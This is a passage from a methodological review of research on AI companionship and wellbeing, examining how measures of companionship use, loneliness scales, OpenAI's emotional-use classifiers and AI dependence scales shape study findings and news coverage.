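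The chat figures are also inconsistent. The paper reports that 92.9% of all donors had at least one companionship chat, but that 47.8% of donors with other main purposes did. Both figures can be right only if about 86% of donors chose companionship as their main purpose. Only 11.8% of the full sample chose it, and choosing it made no detectable difference to whether people donated. One of the two percentages was probably calculated from a different group than the paper states.

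### How the measure changes the wellbeing result

Zhang and colleagues compared each measure with the average of the six wellbeing items described earlier, holding constant age, gender, relationship status, length of use and the seven-item intensity score. People who gave companionship as their main purpose scored 0.48 lower on wellbeing than the others. Wellbeing was 0.27 higher for each additional unit of intensity.

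The coefficient of 0.48 is probably just under half a point on the original wellbeing scale, and being single was associated with a difference of almost the same size (−0.47). The paper calls these coefficients standardised, which would normally make them fractions of a standard deviation, but the models' baseline values of around 4.6 suggest that wellbeing kept its original scale.

The table below gives the results for all three measures with 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of values reasonably compatible with the data. The last column shows how much the companionship difference changes for each additional unit of intensity.

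| Measure of companionship | Link with wellbeing | Change with intensity |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose, forced choice | −0.48 (−0.70 to −0.25) | −0.31 (−0.56 to −0.06) |
| Companionship terms in free text | −0.32 (−0.47 to −0.17) | 0.01 (−0.14 to 0.16) |
| Proportion of donated chats | −0.27 (−0.46 to −0.09) | −0.13 (−0.32 to 0.05) |

The study's most solid finding is that companionship use was associated with lower wellbeing on every measure. The size of the chat figure can't be compared directly with the other two, because it describes a higher proportion of companionship chats, while they describe differences between two groups. The chat figure also doesn't use the "at least one chat" measure behind the 92.9%.

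The finding that companionship is worse for intensive users is much less solid, because it appears clearly only with the forced-choice question. With that question, wellbeing was 0.30 higher for each additional unit of intensity among people with other main purposes. Among those who chose companionship, the difference was close to zero (0.30 − 0.31), so heavier users were no worse off than lighter users. The gap between the groups was wider at higher intensity because heavy users with other main purposes had higher wellbeing than light users with those purposes. With the free-text measure, more intensive use went with higher wellbeing in both groups.

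The results for self-disclosure, or willingness to tell a chatbot personal things, follow a similar pattern. Among people who chose companionship as their main purpose, greater disclosure went with lower wellbeing. The free-text measure showed no clear sign of this, and the team could not get a stable estimate from the equivalent chat-log model.

The benefit of intensive use appears in both models that cover the full sample, but in the chat-log model the coefficient is −0.08, indistinguishable from zero. Part of the benefit may also come from how intensity is measured. The score includes the statement "I am proud to tell people I use character chatbots", which people who feel good about themselves may find easier to agree with. The score also counts how many chatbots a person feels at ease discussing private matters with, which measures emotional use. Holding intensity constant therefore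 removes some of the emotional use that the study set out to examine.

The results also depend heavily on what else the models hold constant. When they account for the number of close friends and relatives and leave out intensity, the forced-choice difference shrinks from −0.48 to −0.22 and the free-text difference from −0.32 to −0.14. Both are then only just distinguishable from zero, while the chat-log figure stays at −0.27. Having more close friends and relatives was linked to wellbeing much more strongly than any measure of companionship was.

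The measure also affects who appears to seek companionship. People with fewer close contacts were more likely to choose the social option, which fits the idea that people use chatbots to make up for a lack of company. This tendency was weaker and uncertain in the free text, and it did not appear in the chats. People with few friends may be more likely to recognise company as their main purpose, while people with many friends may have similar chats but call them entertainment.

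### How classifiers label emotional conversations

Researchers can have an AI model label conversations instead of relying on people's descriptions of themselves, but the labels still depend on the questions the model is given. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) wrote 25 such questions for OpenAI in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*. They ran about 36 million automated classifications on more than 3 million conversations from ordinary use of ChatGPT.

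Each classifier is a written instruction to a language model, which reads all or part of a conversation and answers yes, no or unsure. Five broad classifiers look for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low or high self-esteem, and possible dependence. If one of these answers yes, the system runs the narrower classifiers linked to it, such as "Is the user actively seeking emotional support or comfort from the AI assistant?" If none does, it records "no" for all the linked classifiers without running them. This saves a lot of computing, since most conversations have little emotional content, but a mistake at the broad stage carries through to the narrow one. For example, a cheerful user who says goodnight to ChatGPT every evening might show no loneliness or distress, so the system would never check for affection.

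The analysis focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people speak with ChatGPT aloud. The team compared a random sample of voice users with "power users", who had been among the feature's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. Power users triggered every classifier more often, but among about 6,000 who spoke mainly English, most triggered most classifiers rarely or never. The top tenth triggered them regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. A platform-wide average would hide these people, and it can't be calculated from this study because the sample deliberately overrepresented heavy voice users.

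Some classifiers cover more than their names suggest. The affectionate language classifier also counts appreciative language and gives "Thank you for being here" as an example, so politeness could trigger it. Six of the 20 narrow classifiers examine only ChatGPT's messages, for things like pet names and personal questions. OpenAI's design of the chatbot can trigger these classifiers, whatever the user wants from it. If OpenAI made ChatGPT warmer, these measures of emotional use could rise with no change in what users said.

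In the trial, longer conversations were also more likely to be falsely labelled positive, because the team ran the narrow classifiers on each message and labelled the whole conversation positive if any message was. With a 1% chance of a false alarm per message, a conversation of 100 messages would have a 63% chance of a false label if errors were independent. Phang and colleagues acknowledge this bias and ran an adjusted analysis. For the platform data, the model judged each conversation as a whole, which avoids this particular build-up of errors.

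The team tested the classifiers on only a small set of internal examples and analysed only English text. They also warn that accuracy depends on the model doing the labelling. To protect privacy, nobody read the platform conversations, so nobody could check the labels against them. Zhang and colleagues did compare their AI labels with human judgements and found 92% agreement for the free-text answers, but they checked only 50 answers, so the true rate could plausibly be several points higher or lower.

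Phang and colleagues matched their labels to survey answers from about 400 users and found that people who agreed with "I consider ChatGPT to be a friend" triggered the emotional classifiers more often. This is useful evidence that the labels are valid, because surveys and classifiers make different kinds of errors. But some of the agreement follows from the definitions. The classifier for relieving loneliness counts calling the chatbot a friend as a sign, so a person who calls ChatGPT a friend both in conversation and in the survey will score on both.

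### Narrow and broad definitions

A narrow definition of emotional use would count only people who treat a chatbot as a friend or partner, or who regularly turn to it for comfort. This closely fits the main public worry, that chatbots will replace other people. It also excludes teenagers who tried Character.AI once out of curiosity, so headlines about companionship wouldn't be based on them. If asking for any kind of advice counted, most of the young people Gallup surveyed would be emotional users, and readers would learn little about them from the term.

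A narrow definition that relies on people's own labels will miss many of the people it is meant to find. Some are embarrassed, some have several purposes and have to pick one, and some began with homework and drifted into talking about their parents. Risk does not depend on the label either. Among the Character.AI conversations that Zhang and colleagues classed as highly self-disclosing, 18.0% involved suicidal thoughts. A company needs to respond well to such conversations whether the user came for companionship or for fun, so a broad definition makes more sense for deciding how many people need protection.

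A broad category is a drawback for research on wellbeing because it groups together people whose experiences may differ. In *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, Chen, Yang and Chang (2026) surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou, China. They counted seeking company, expressing feelings and seeking reassurance as companionship use, and 39.3% of the sample qualified. These users scored about 1.2 points lower than the others on a three-question loneliness scale. Among these users, however, those who were more emotionally dependent on AI were lonelier.

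Gallup found the opposite for use itself, as young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier. The two surveys differ in age group, country and definition, and may also differ in comparison group. Older people who use AI for company may be more confident with technology than those who don't. Chen and colleagues adjusted for digital circumstances, but their sample was not random. Neither survey can show whether AI changed how lonely anyone felt.

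A narrow definition is better for claims about companionship and wellbeing, provided that researchers let people report more than one purpose. They could list personal advice, comfort, role-play and company separately, ask how often a person used AI for each in the past month, and publish all the answers. Readers who prefer a broader definition could then combine the categories, but nobody could separate them if the survey asked only about "emotional support or advice".

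## Does the choice of loneliness question change the finding?

Studies of AI measure loneliness in different ways. The Replika trial used 20 statements, Chen and colleagues asked older people in Guangzhou three questions, and Zhang and colleagues included a single statement about loneliness in a wider wellbeing score. *Single-item versus scale*, a Canadian comparison of loneliness measures, cites reviews that found more than 60 scales, with no agreement on which is best.

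The choice of question can change what a study finds. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults over a year. People who increased their social use of chatbots later reported feeling more emotionally isolated, but their scores on a broader measure of social connection did not decline significantly.

### Loneliness, isolation and connection

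A person can have few contacts without feeling lonely, so some researchers report loneliness and social isolation separately. For example, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured loneliness and, separately, how many people participants interacted with in person.

Social connection is broader than loneliness and can cover how many people someone knows, how close they are to those people, how much help they get from them and whether they feel they belong. *Measures of social connectedness in adult populations*, a systematic review, includes loneliness scales. A "social connection" score may therefore reflect feelings, contacts or both, depending on the questions.

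Many psychologists also divide loneliness into two types. In *How (Not) to Measure Loneliness*, Maes, Qualter and colleagues (2022) define emotional loneliness as the sense of lacking close attachments, such as people who really know and understand you. They define social loneliness as the sense of lacking a network of people to talk to, spend time with and belong to. The distinction goes back to the sociologist Robert Weiss, who admitted that he understood little about emotional isolation and was even less confident about social isolation.

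### What the scales ask

The UCLA Loneliness Scale dates from 1978, but researchers mostly cite the 1980 revision. People rate how often each of 20 statements applies to them, from "never" to "often". About 64% of the studies in a large database that Maes and colleagues compiled used some version of the scale.

Because 20 statements take up a lot of a questionnaire, researchers have shortened the scale several times. The two common eight-item versions don't contain all the same items. The three-item version, which Hughes and colleagues published in 2004 for large surveys, covers lacking companionship, feeling left out and feeling isolated from others.

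The De Jong Gierveld scale comes from the Netherlands and has 11 items, or six in its short form. Researchers use it mostly with older adults in Europe.

| Measure | Sample items | What the items cover |
|---|---|---|
| UCLA, 20 items | "No one really knows me well"; "There are people I can talk to" | Lonely feelings, and judgements about one's relationships |
| UCLA, 8 items (Hays and DiMatteo's version) | "I feel left out"; "I am an outgoing person" | A similar mixture, with more weight on each item |
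| Three-Item Loneliness Scale | "I lack companionship"; "I feel isolated from others" | Mainly lonely feelings |
| De Jong Gierveld, 6 or 11 items | "I experience a general sense of emptiness"; "There are many people I can trust completely" | Distress, and judgements about support |
| Direct single item | "I often feel lonely" | Lonely feelings, by name |

The three-item scale does not measure exactly the same thing as the 20-item one. In *Reclassifying the UCLA ‘Loneliness’ Scales*, Maher, Dragostinov and colleagues used answers from 21,589 people to test which of the 1,140 possible sets of three items best reproduced the full score. The best set accounted for 85% of the variation in the full score, and the usual three items accounted for 71%. Both figures are inflated because the short scales' items are also part of the full scale. After a correction for this overlap, they fall to 70% and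 59%.

The usual three items do worse because Hughes and colleagues took them all from one cluster of related items, about feeling lonely or cut off. The full 20-item scale has two other clusters, about having people to turn to and about fitting in with a group. If someone feels more left out but her friendships don't change, her three-item score could rise a good deal and her 20-item score only a little. Hughes and colleagues gave their scale a separate name, but researchers and government offices often call it the "UCLA 3-item Loneliness Scale". This is a case of the jingle fallacy, which is assuming that two measures are the same because they share a name.

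Some items in loneliness scales arguably don't measure loneliness. Maes and colleagues reviewed each item in the eight most common scales and found such items in every scale. They rejected half of the items in the most used scale for children, including "I'm good at working with other children", and two of the 20 in the UCLA scale, "I am an outgoing person" and "I am unhappy being so withdrawn".

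Researchers reverse the score for "I am an outgoing person", so answering "never" adds four points and answering "often" adds one. A shy person with a happy marriage and good friends can therefore score three points higher than an outgoing person with the same relationships. Three points is 5% of the range of the 20-item scale and 12.5% of the range of Hays and DiMatteo's eight-item version, which kept both rejected items. If a companion app attracts shy people, its users will look a little lonelier than they are. *Psychometric properties of the short-form UCLA Loneliness Scale (ULS-8) among Chinese adolescents* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2018) examined a six-item version that leaves out the two reversed items.

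How answers are scored can matter as much as the questions. Under the developers' scoring rule for the De Jong Gierveld scale, each answer counts as either lonely or not lonely, and "more or less" counts as lonely whether the statement describes loneliness or its absence. A person who answers "more or less" to all 11 statements therefore gets the maximum loneliness score. Other researchers have questioned this rule, and it is unclear whether every study has followed it.

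### Why scales avoid the word "lonely"

None of the UCLA or De Jong Gierveld items contains the word "lonely", so psychologists call them indirect. Direct items use the word. The UCLA scale's developers distrusted direct questions because they expected people to hide their loneliness. The systematic review *Does unemployment lead to greater levels of loneliness?* points out that people can fill in an indirect scale without openly admitting that they are lonely.

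Some evidence suggests that using the word "lonely" in a question changes the answers. *Would the Real Loneliness Please Stand Up?* (Mund, Maes and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier studies in which men reported less loneliness than women on direct questions, but the gap disappeared or reversed on indirect ones. Men may be less willing to admit loneliness when asked directly. Or they may have fewer people to confide in, which would raise their scores on indirect scales whether or not they feel lonely.

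Mund and colleagues also asked people in 608 couples to rate their partner's loneliness. Ratings on the direct item were only weakly correlated with ratings of the same partner on the indirect scales (0.07 to 0.15). The researchers suggest that people are uncomfortable calling their partner lonely because it reflects on themselves.

Avoiding the word has a cost, because the items that replace it bring in other things. In a survey of 697 German speakers, mostly students, Mund and colleagues compared the 20-item UCLA scale with the statement "I feel lonely". The two correlated at 0.57, so they overlap a good deal but are far from interchangeable. They also gave different pictures of who is lonely:

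| Compared with | 20-item UCLA scale | "I feel lonely" |
|---|---|---|
| Sociability (liking to be with people) | −0.42 | −0.06 |
| How often people do things with friends | −0.45 | −0.17 |
| How often people are in touch with their closest friends | −0.27 | −0.02 |
| Satisfaction with life | −0.53 | −0.49 |

The choice of measure hardly affects the link between loneliness and life satisfaction, but it determines whether loneliness appears closely related to seeing friends. This matters for AI because many people worry that chatbots take time away from friends. If heavy users do see their friends less, a study with the 20-item scale will probably find them lonelier, while a study that asks about loneliness by name might find little difference.

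Maher and colleagues conclude that the UCLA scale mixes loneliness with what they call social disconnection, a person's judgement of their relationships. Maes and colleagues accept most of the same items as measures of social loneliness. They disagree partly about what "loneliness" should mean, so data can't fully settle the question. The narrower meaning, which leaves out judgements of relationships, seems more useful for research on chatbots, because a study can then measure time with friends separately and test whether it is correlated with feeling lonely. If the loneliness score already includes judgements about friends, some of that correlation comes from the questions themselves.

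### Can one question be enough?

Psychologists have long objected that a single answer contains too much random error. Researchers can check this by asking the same people the question again. If loneliness never changed, the correlation between the two sets of answers would equal the item's reliability. But real changes in loneliness also lower the correlation.

Mund and colleagues separated measurement error from real changes in loneliness by asking 411 people three times, two weeks apart. If an item has reliability *r* and true loneliness correlates at *s* over two weeks, answers should correlate at *r* × *s* over two weeks and *r* × *s* × *s* over four. Multiplying the correlations for the two two-week intervals and dividing by the four-week correlation therefore gives *r*. The team estimated a reliability of 0.71 for "I feel lonely", 0.77 for "How often do you feel lonely?" and 0.82 for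 "I feel alone". Two earlier studies that used a different model estimated lower reliabilities for single items, between about 0.46 and 0.60.

In *One Lone Item*, Maher, Dragostinov and colleagues make the strongest case for asking about loneliness directly. They tested "I often feel lonely", which they call the One-item Loneliness scale, with 352 people recruited in pairs, mostly couples and friends. Each person answered for themselves and described the other. When 156 of them answered again 10 to 14 days later, the item had a retest correlation of 0.74, about the same as the three-item scale (0.72).

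The pairs also let the team estimate how closely the two measures agree once error is removed. To avoid shared-method bias, the team compared, for example, Anna's own answer to "I often feel lonely" with her husband's rating of her on the three-item scale. Such correlations are always modest because a husband knows only some of what his wife feels. The team therefore divided them by the correlation between self-ratings and partner ratings on the same measure, which averaged 0.43 (0.39 for the single item and 0.47 for the three-item scale). The result was 0.97, which implies that the correlation across people and measures was about 0.42, almost as high as when both partners used the same measure.

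The unadjusted correlation was a little over 0.7, which is closer to what a researcher with ordinary survey data would see. The adjustment also can't remove a bias that both people share, as when a wife hides her loneliness and her husband also rates her as less lonely than she is. And the sample was small enough for the method to give an impossible correlation of −1.02 between "I often feel lonely" and "I rarely feel lonely". Even so, the direct item seems to measure much the same thing as the three indirect ones, and the other person's ratings gave no evidence that the word "lonely" had distorted people's answers about themselves.

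Maher and colleagues did not compare chatbot users with other people, though, so their study can't rule out the difference in candour described earlier, which would affect answers to a direct question.

The wording of a single item can also determine whether it measures brief or lasting loneliness. People responding to "I often feel lonely" describe their lives in general. In *Identifying daily-living features related to loneliness*, participants answered "How lonely do you feel right now?" five times a day on a scale from 0 to 10. The momentary question is better for testing whether an evening with a chatbot relieves loneliness, and the general one is better for testing whether a year of such evenings makes people lonelier.

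Answers to single items in general seem to fluctuate more over time than scores on scales. In an analysis that Mund and colleagues cite, about half of the variation in answers to single items was temporary, compared with about a quarter for the six-item De Jong Gierveld scale. Temporary variation includes careless answers as well as real changes in feeling, which a study of chatbots is trying to detect.

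### Folk and Dunn's two measures

Folk and Dunn's study had 2,149 participants, half of them in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States, Canada and Australia. Their average age was 40. The researchers surveyed them four times over 12 months, and 979 people (46%) completed all four surveys. Another 466 completed three.

*Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study in which researchers asked people how often they had used chatbots for social purposes over the past four months and how emotionally isolated they had felt from other people over the same period. A separate, broader measure covered social connection. The researchers also asked about major events such as moving house, a breakup, a new relationship or becoming a parent.

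"Social purposes" covered regular social conversation, seeking companionship, and asking for advice on life decisions. Someone who asked ChatGPT whether to accept a job in Leeds therefore counted as a social user, as did someone who chatted with a Replika partner every night. In each survey, between 26% and 30% of participants reported some social use, much higher than the 4% of American adults who told Pew that they use chatbots for company. The advice category probably explains part of the gap.

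Including advice also complicates the result, because people ask for advice when something is going wrong. Trouble at work or with a friend could lead someone to consult a chatbot in spring and feel isolated by summer, even if the chatbot did not cause the isolation. The questions about major events help with this problem. A breakup, for example, tended to precede lower social connection but not more chatbot use. But these questions would miss more gradual problems, such as a slow falling-out with a sister.

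The researchers then tested whether each thing predicted the other four months later:

| Measure | Did it predict more social chatbot use? | Did more social chatbot use predict it getting worse? |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional isolation, one item | Yes | Yes |
| Social connection, broader measure | Yes | No significant link |

Both measures support the idea that people turn to chatbots when they feel lonely or disconnected, but only the single item supports the more worrying idea that chatbots then make those feelings worse. The statistical models for repeated surveys raise further questions about cause and effect, but even a perfect model would not explain why the two measures give different results.

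### Is there a difference to explain?

Finding a significant link between chatbot use and emotional isolation, but not between chatbot use and social connection, doesn't show that the two links differ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a given rise in chatbot use predicts that emotional isolation worsens by 0.06 standard deviations and social connection by 0.03, and that each estimate has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of 0.025. Only the first estimate would be significant at the 5% level, even though the gap between the two is about the size of one standard error.

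The estimate for isolation is then 2.4 standard errors from zero (p = 0.02), which counts as significant, while the estimate for connection is 1.2 standard errors from zero (p = 0.23). But the two estimates are only 0.03 apart. If their chance errors were independent, a gap at least that large would occur about 40% of the time even if the true links were identical. The errors probably aren't independent, since the same people answered both questions, but even with a correlation of 0.5 between them, the chance of such a gap would be 23%.

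The connection result in this example doesn't rule out harm either. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.02 to 0.08, which includes both zero and the 0.06 found for isolation.

Researchers can test whether two loneliness measures correlate differently with another variable. Mund and colleagues did this by fitting a statistical model twice, once letting the two correlations differ and once forcing them to be equal. If the model fits the data clearly worse when they are forced to be equal, the correlations differ. The UCLA scale and "I feel lonely" differed in their correlations with sociability and with contact with friends, at a strict threshold of p < 0.001. The abstract of Folk and Dunn's paper reports no such comparison between isolation and connection.

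The link with isolation could also be due to chance. If chatbot use had no effect on either measure, two independent tests would give at least one significant result about 10% of the time, compared with 5% for a single test. The risk grows with each additional analysis that researchers could have chosen. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution about strong conclusions for that reason.

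### Sensitive, noisy or different

If the difference is real, the single item may be more sensitive. Dunn favours this explanation in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, an article about research on technology and loneliness. She argues that chatbots would have fairly subtle effects, which should appear in people's feelings of isolation before their "more stable self-image". Answers to single items also vary more over time, which fits her account.

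The broader measure can change within four months, however, because social connection fell over that period after a breakup. So Dunn's explanation requires chatbots to have a smaller effect than losing a partner, which is easy to believe. The wording of the isolation question fits her account less well. It covered the past four months as a whole, and people who can't recall how they felt over that long may answer partly from their current mood and partly from their general view of themselves.

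The single item may instead be noisier. When Maher and colleagues analyzed individual statements, they found a retest correlation of 0.59 for "I feel isolated from others", which is close to Folk and Dunn's question, and 0.74 for "I often feel lonely". The good results for the direct item therefore may not apply to a question about isolation.

Random error in an outcome usually hides a link, so it is an unlikely reason for finding a link only on the weaker measure. But random error in people's earlier loneliness answers can create a false link. Lonely people use chatbots more, so a researcher has to adjust for how lonely they already were. If the earlier answers measure this poorly, the adjustment is incomplete, and the remaining difference can look like an effect of the chatbot. How far this applies depends on the statistical model.

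The two measures may also capture different things. In the pairs study, Maher and colleagues found that once they accounted for the emotional items of the De Jong Gierveld scale, people's judgements about their social network added almost nothing to the prediction of lonely feelings. Someone could keep the same friends, value them as much as before and still feel lonelier after months of confiding in a chatbot.

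This explanation and Dunn's lead to different predictions. If social connection is merely slow to change, it should also decline when people keep up heavy use for several years, but if it is a separate construct, it may never decline. It is too early to choose between the explanations because a year of data can't distinguish them and the result could be due to chance.

Researchers could learn more by using several loneliness measures in the same study. According to *Does unemployment lead to greater levels of loneliness?*, the UK's Office for National Statistics regards a direct question together with a scale as the gold standard, but only three of the studies in that review used both. Using both adds little to a survey. In a European survey of older people described in *The effect of loneliness on depressive symptoms in the 65+ European population*, participants answered the three-item scale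 and "How much of the time do you feel lonely?", four questions in all. Researchers studying chatbots could also count participants' recent face-to-face contacts and commit in advance to reporting every result.

### What reached the public

News coverage made the finding sound simpler and stronger. Hedrih explains both measures in the body of the article, but the headline mentions only "feelings of loneliness". Folk and Dunn report both results in their abstract, then do much the same in its closing summary. The Association for Psychological Science also distinguishes the measures, but its article says increased chatbot use "led to" increased emotional isolation, which a survey of people's ordinary behaviour can't establish. Dunn, quoted in the article, is more careful, using "appears" and "potentially".

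*Lonely?*, which the Malaysian newspaper The Star took from the American magazine Inc., goes further. Its full headline includes the claim that talking to a chatbot "will just make you lonelier". The article reports that after people increased their use of AI, they tended to feel "more isolated and less socially connected". Folk and Dunn did find that people tended to feel more isolated, but not that they felt less socially connected. The article includes the researchers' warning that the results are not definitive, but it comes several sentences after the statement that the answer is "a pretty clear no".

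## Do AI dependence scales measure harm or ordinary use?

Studies that link AI dependence to loneliness or depression usually measure dependence with a scale. Most of these scales combine statements about harm, such as losing sleep, with statements about finding AI useful, absorbing or comforting. People can therefore score high because their AI use is harming them or because the tool works well for them.

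### Old scales with a new word

Many AI dependence scales began as scales for something else. In their review of 37 studies, Dagnino and colleagues list adaptations of scales for smartphones, social media, mobile apps and computers. One study of AI friendship apps took seven items from a scale for fast-food addiction. Another study used a smartphone scale without reporting any changes. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence*, a study of adolescents, adapted a scale of emotional dependence on other people by replacing the romantic partner with AI.

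Borrowing survey items saves time, and careful teams check that the reworded versions work. In the adolescent study, five experts reviewed the reworded items, and the team tested them before the main survey. But some items make less sense when they are reworded to be about AI. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, young adults rated the statement "When an AI chatbot distances itself from me I feel an unbearable emptiness". A partner can become distant, but it is hard to say what that would mean for a chatbot.

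Dependence on chatbots is hard to interpret because people use them for work as well as leisure. It can resemble a gamer's inability to get through a morning without playing, which is probably a problem, or an office worker's reliance on email, which probably isn't. The five-item Dependence on AI scale (DAI) includes an item on whether people worry about falling behind in their tasks or projects without AI. A student whose classmates all use ChatGPT may agree because the worry is realistic. *AI dependency and academic motivation in higher education* used a scale derived from the Internet Addiction Test. Students score higher on it if they call AI "an indispensable part of my knowledge system or external brain", which many people could say about a search engine.

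### What three scales ask

The scales also differ in how much of their content is about harm. The table compares three of them. The wording for the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale comes from *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, which replaced "ChatGPT" with a more general term.

| Scale | Origin | An item about use or reliance | An item about harm or lost control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, 11 items | Criteria for internet gaming disorder | "I become fully absorbed when using AI chatbot" | "I suffer from sleep deprivation due to excessive use of AI chatbots" |
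| AI Dependence Scale, 5 items | A smartphone addiction scale | "I rely too much on AI" | Having tried and failed to spend less time on AI |
| LLM-D12, 12 items | Written for large language models, the technology behind chatbots | "It is my go-to for assistance in decision-making" | None; the closest is "Making decisions without it feels somewhat uneasy" |

The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale covers harm most directly. Its items cover lost sleep, putting off necessary tasks, and hiding one's use from family, friends or therapists. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (Vasiliu, 2026) reports that the scale's developers tested it on 1,040 Taiwanese adults and found that higher scores were associated with more depression.

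Some of that correlation probably comes from the items themselves. One is "I have lost interest in previously enjoyable activities due to using AI chatbots", and loss of interest is a core symptom of depression. The words "due to" are meant to exclude people who lost interest for other reasons, but respondents then have to work out the cause of their own feelings, which people do poorly. A depressed person who spends her evenings on Character.AI could easily blame the app for a loss of interest that her depression caused.

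Scales that ask how people feel without AI have a similar problem when the outcome is anxiety. The AI Dependence Scale includes "I feel anxious and upset when I cannot use artificial intelligence". The DAI includes "I feel unprotected when I do not have access to AI" and the worry about falling behind. *When cognitive offloading becomes dependence* uses the DAI to explain burnout and anxiety among students.

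A rough calculation suggests that this overlap alone could produce a correlation of about 0.28 between the DAI and anxiety. The DAI's five items had an alpha of 0.76 in that study, which implies an average correlation of about 0.39 between items. If, to use invented numbers, the two worry items each correlated at 0.5 with an anxiety score and the other three didn't correlate with it at all, the DAI total would still correlate with anxiety at 0.28. Correlations reported in this field are often about that size. *Anxiety and Depression Associated With the Dependent Use of Generative AI*, a study of medical students, reported that AI dependence correlated at 0.28 with stress, 0.32 with depression and 0.34 with anxiety. The calculation doesn't show that overlap produced those figures, but a researcher could check by dropping the worry items and recalculating the correlations.

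### Comfort that counts as dependence

*LLM-D12* (Yankouskaya, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) divides dependence into two parts, each measured with six statements. Instrumental dependency means relying on a language model for tasks and decisions, while relationship dependency means treating it as company. People rate each statement from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 6 ("strongly agree").

Agreeing with the relationship item "It helps me feel less alone when I need to talk to someone" raises a person's dependency score, although the statement describes a benefit. Another item, "It adds to my social life, making socializing more engaging and interesting", also describes a benefit.

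Tran, El-Haj and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale*, gave the LLM-D12 to 386 people in Spain. They estimated how closely each of the six relationship items followed what the six have in common. The item about feeling less alone had the highest figure, 0.92 out of a possible 1. Relationship dependency, as this scale measures it, is therefore very close to finding comfort in a chatbot.

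A second item mentions feeling less alone, so comfort can raise the total a lot. Someone who answers 5 to both items and gives the lowest-scoring answer to the other four gets 14 points out of 36, compared with an average of 13 in the Spanish sample. This person would count as slightly more dependent than average without sharing anything private with the chatbot or treating it as a companion.

The overlap makes any correlation between this scale and loneliness hard to interpret, because it can push the result in either direction. Lonely people have more reason to agree that a chatbot makes them feel less alone, which would link dependency with loneliness even if chatbots did no harm. But if the comfort works, it should also lower people's loneliness scores, which would weaken or reverse the link. In a study over time, the same comforting conversation could improve someone's loneliness score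 and worsen their dependency score. Researchers who treat loneliness and dependence as separate outcomes, as the OpenAI and MIT trial did, need to make sure their items don't overlap in this way.

Comfort from a chatbot could be an early step towards dependence, since people often become dependent on something because it relieves a bad feeling, as a nervous drinker may come to rely on wine at parties. That is a reasonable case for keeping the item about comfort, but a study can only test whether comfort leads to dependence if it measures the two separately.

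The second item, "It helps me feel less alone, reducing the need to talk to others", comes closer to addressing the worry that chatbots replace people. But it combines two claims, so someone who feels less alone after a chat and then phones a friend has no good way to answer. The Turkish translation in *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model Dependency Scale* (Coşkun Aslan, Uncular and colleagues, 2026) reverses cause and effect. It says roughly that the chatbot makes the respondent feel less alone by reducing their need to talk to others.

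The developers don't present the LLM-D12 as a measure of harm. Tran and colleagues, three of whom helped develop the original scale, write that there is little evidence linking this kind of dependency to worse wellbeing, thinking or social life, and that it is "premature" to treat dependency as inherently problematic. Newspaper readers who see "dependency" in a headline are unlikely to know that the term doesn't imply harm here.

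### What 37 studies said and what they asked

Dagnino and colleagues sorted the studies by the three meanings of problematic AI use described earlier, which are addiction or compulsive use, overreliance on AI for thinking, and emotional dependence on a chatbot.

The reviewers then read each study's items, where they could find them, and compared them with the study's stated meaning. The table below shows the number of studies in each combination. Three studies appear twice because they fit more than one category, and six do not appear.

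| What the study said it measured | Items about addiction | Items about reliance for thinking | Items about emotional attachment | Mixed or unclear items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addiction or compulsive use | 7 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Overreliance for thinking | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Emotional dependence | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| No definition | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Among the 29 entries that defined dependence, only 10 used items that matched their definition. The mismatch was worst for emotional dependence, the kind most relevant to loneliness. Of the six studies presented as being about emotional dependence, four used addiction items and only one used items about attachment. So a reader who wants to know whether attached users are lonelier will find mostly evidence about compulsive users.

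The exact counts depend on judgement, and the reviewers acknowledge that others might classify some studies differently. For example, they spread studies that used the DAI across three columns, although at least one of those studies also used another scale. But even if they misjudged several studies, a large mismatch would remain.

Shortening a scale can also change what it measures. *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* describes the AIDep-22 as a 22-item scale covering emotional dependence, reliance on AI for tasks, reliance on AI for thinking, and loss of control. *AI dependency and academic self-efficacy among university students* uses nine of those items and leaves out the emotional ones. Both studies report "AI dependence", but a student who confides in a chatbot every night and does her own coursework could score much higher in the first study than in the second.

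Dagnino and colleagues also warn against treating all reliance as a problem. People have long relied on calculators and search engines, and handing routine work to AI may simply be efficient. In one AIDep-22 item, students report whether they give AI almost all their academic tasks because it does them faster and better. That is worrying for a student who is supposed to be learning to write, but a similar answer from an accountant about routine paperwork might describe a good use of software. The item can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't measure what the person has lost.

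### People who call themselves dependent

Researchers can test a dependence scale by comparing its scores with people's own judgments of whether they are dependent. For *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Ashlee Milton and colleagues surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week. Of these, 74 somewhat or strongly agreed that they were dependent on chatbots. Yet the overall scores of these 74 people fell on the "disagree" side of every dependence scale in the survey.

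Milton and colleagues conclude that the scales fail to capture what dependence is like for young adults. Participants wrote about turning to AI first for almost everything, letting it make decisions and feeling their own abilities fade. One said they had learned less because AI did their schoolwork. Scales that come from research on gaming or smartphones have few items about losing a skill, so they could easily miss this.

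Alternatively, the scales may have been right, and the 74 people may have been using "dependent" in a looser, everyday sense. Their median answer to "I rely too much on AI chatbots" was 2 on a four-point scale, which means they disagreed. Many of them apparently considered themselves dependent but did not think they relied on chatbots too much.

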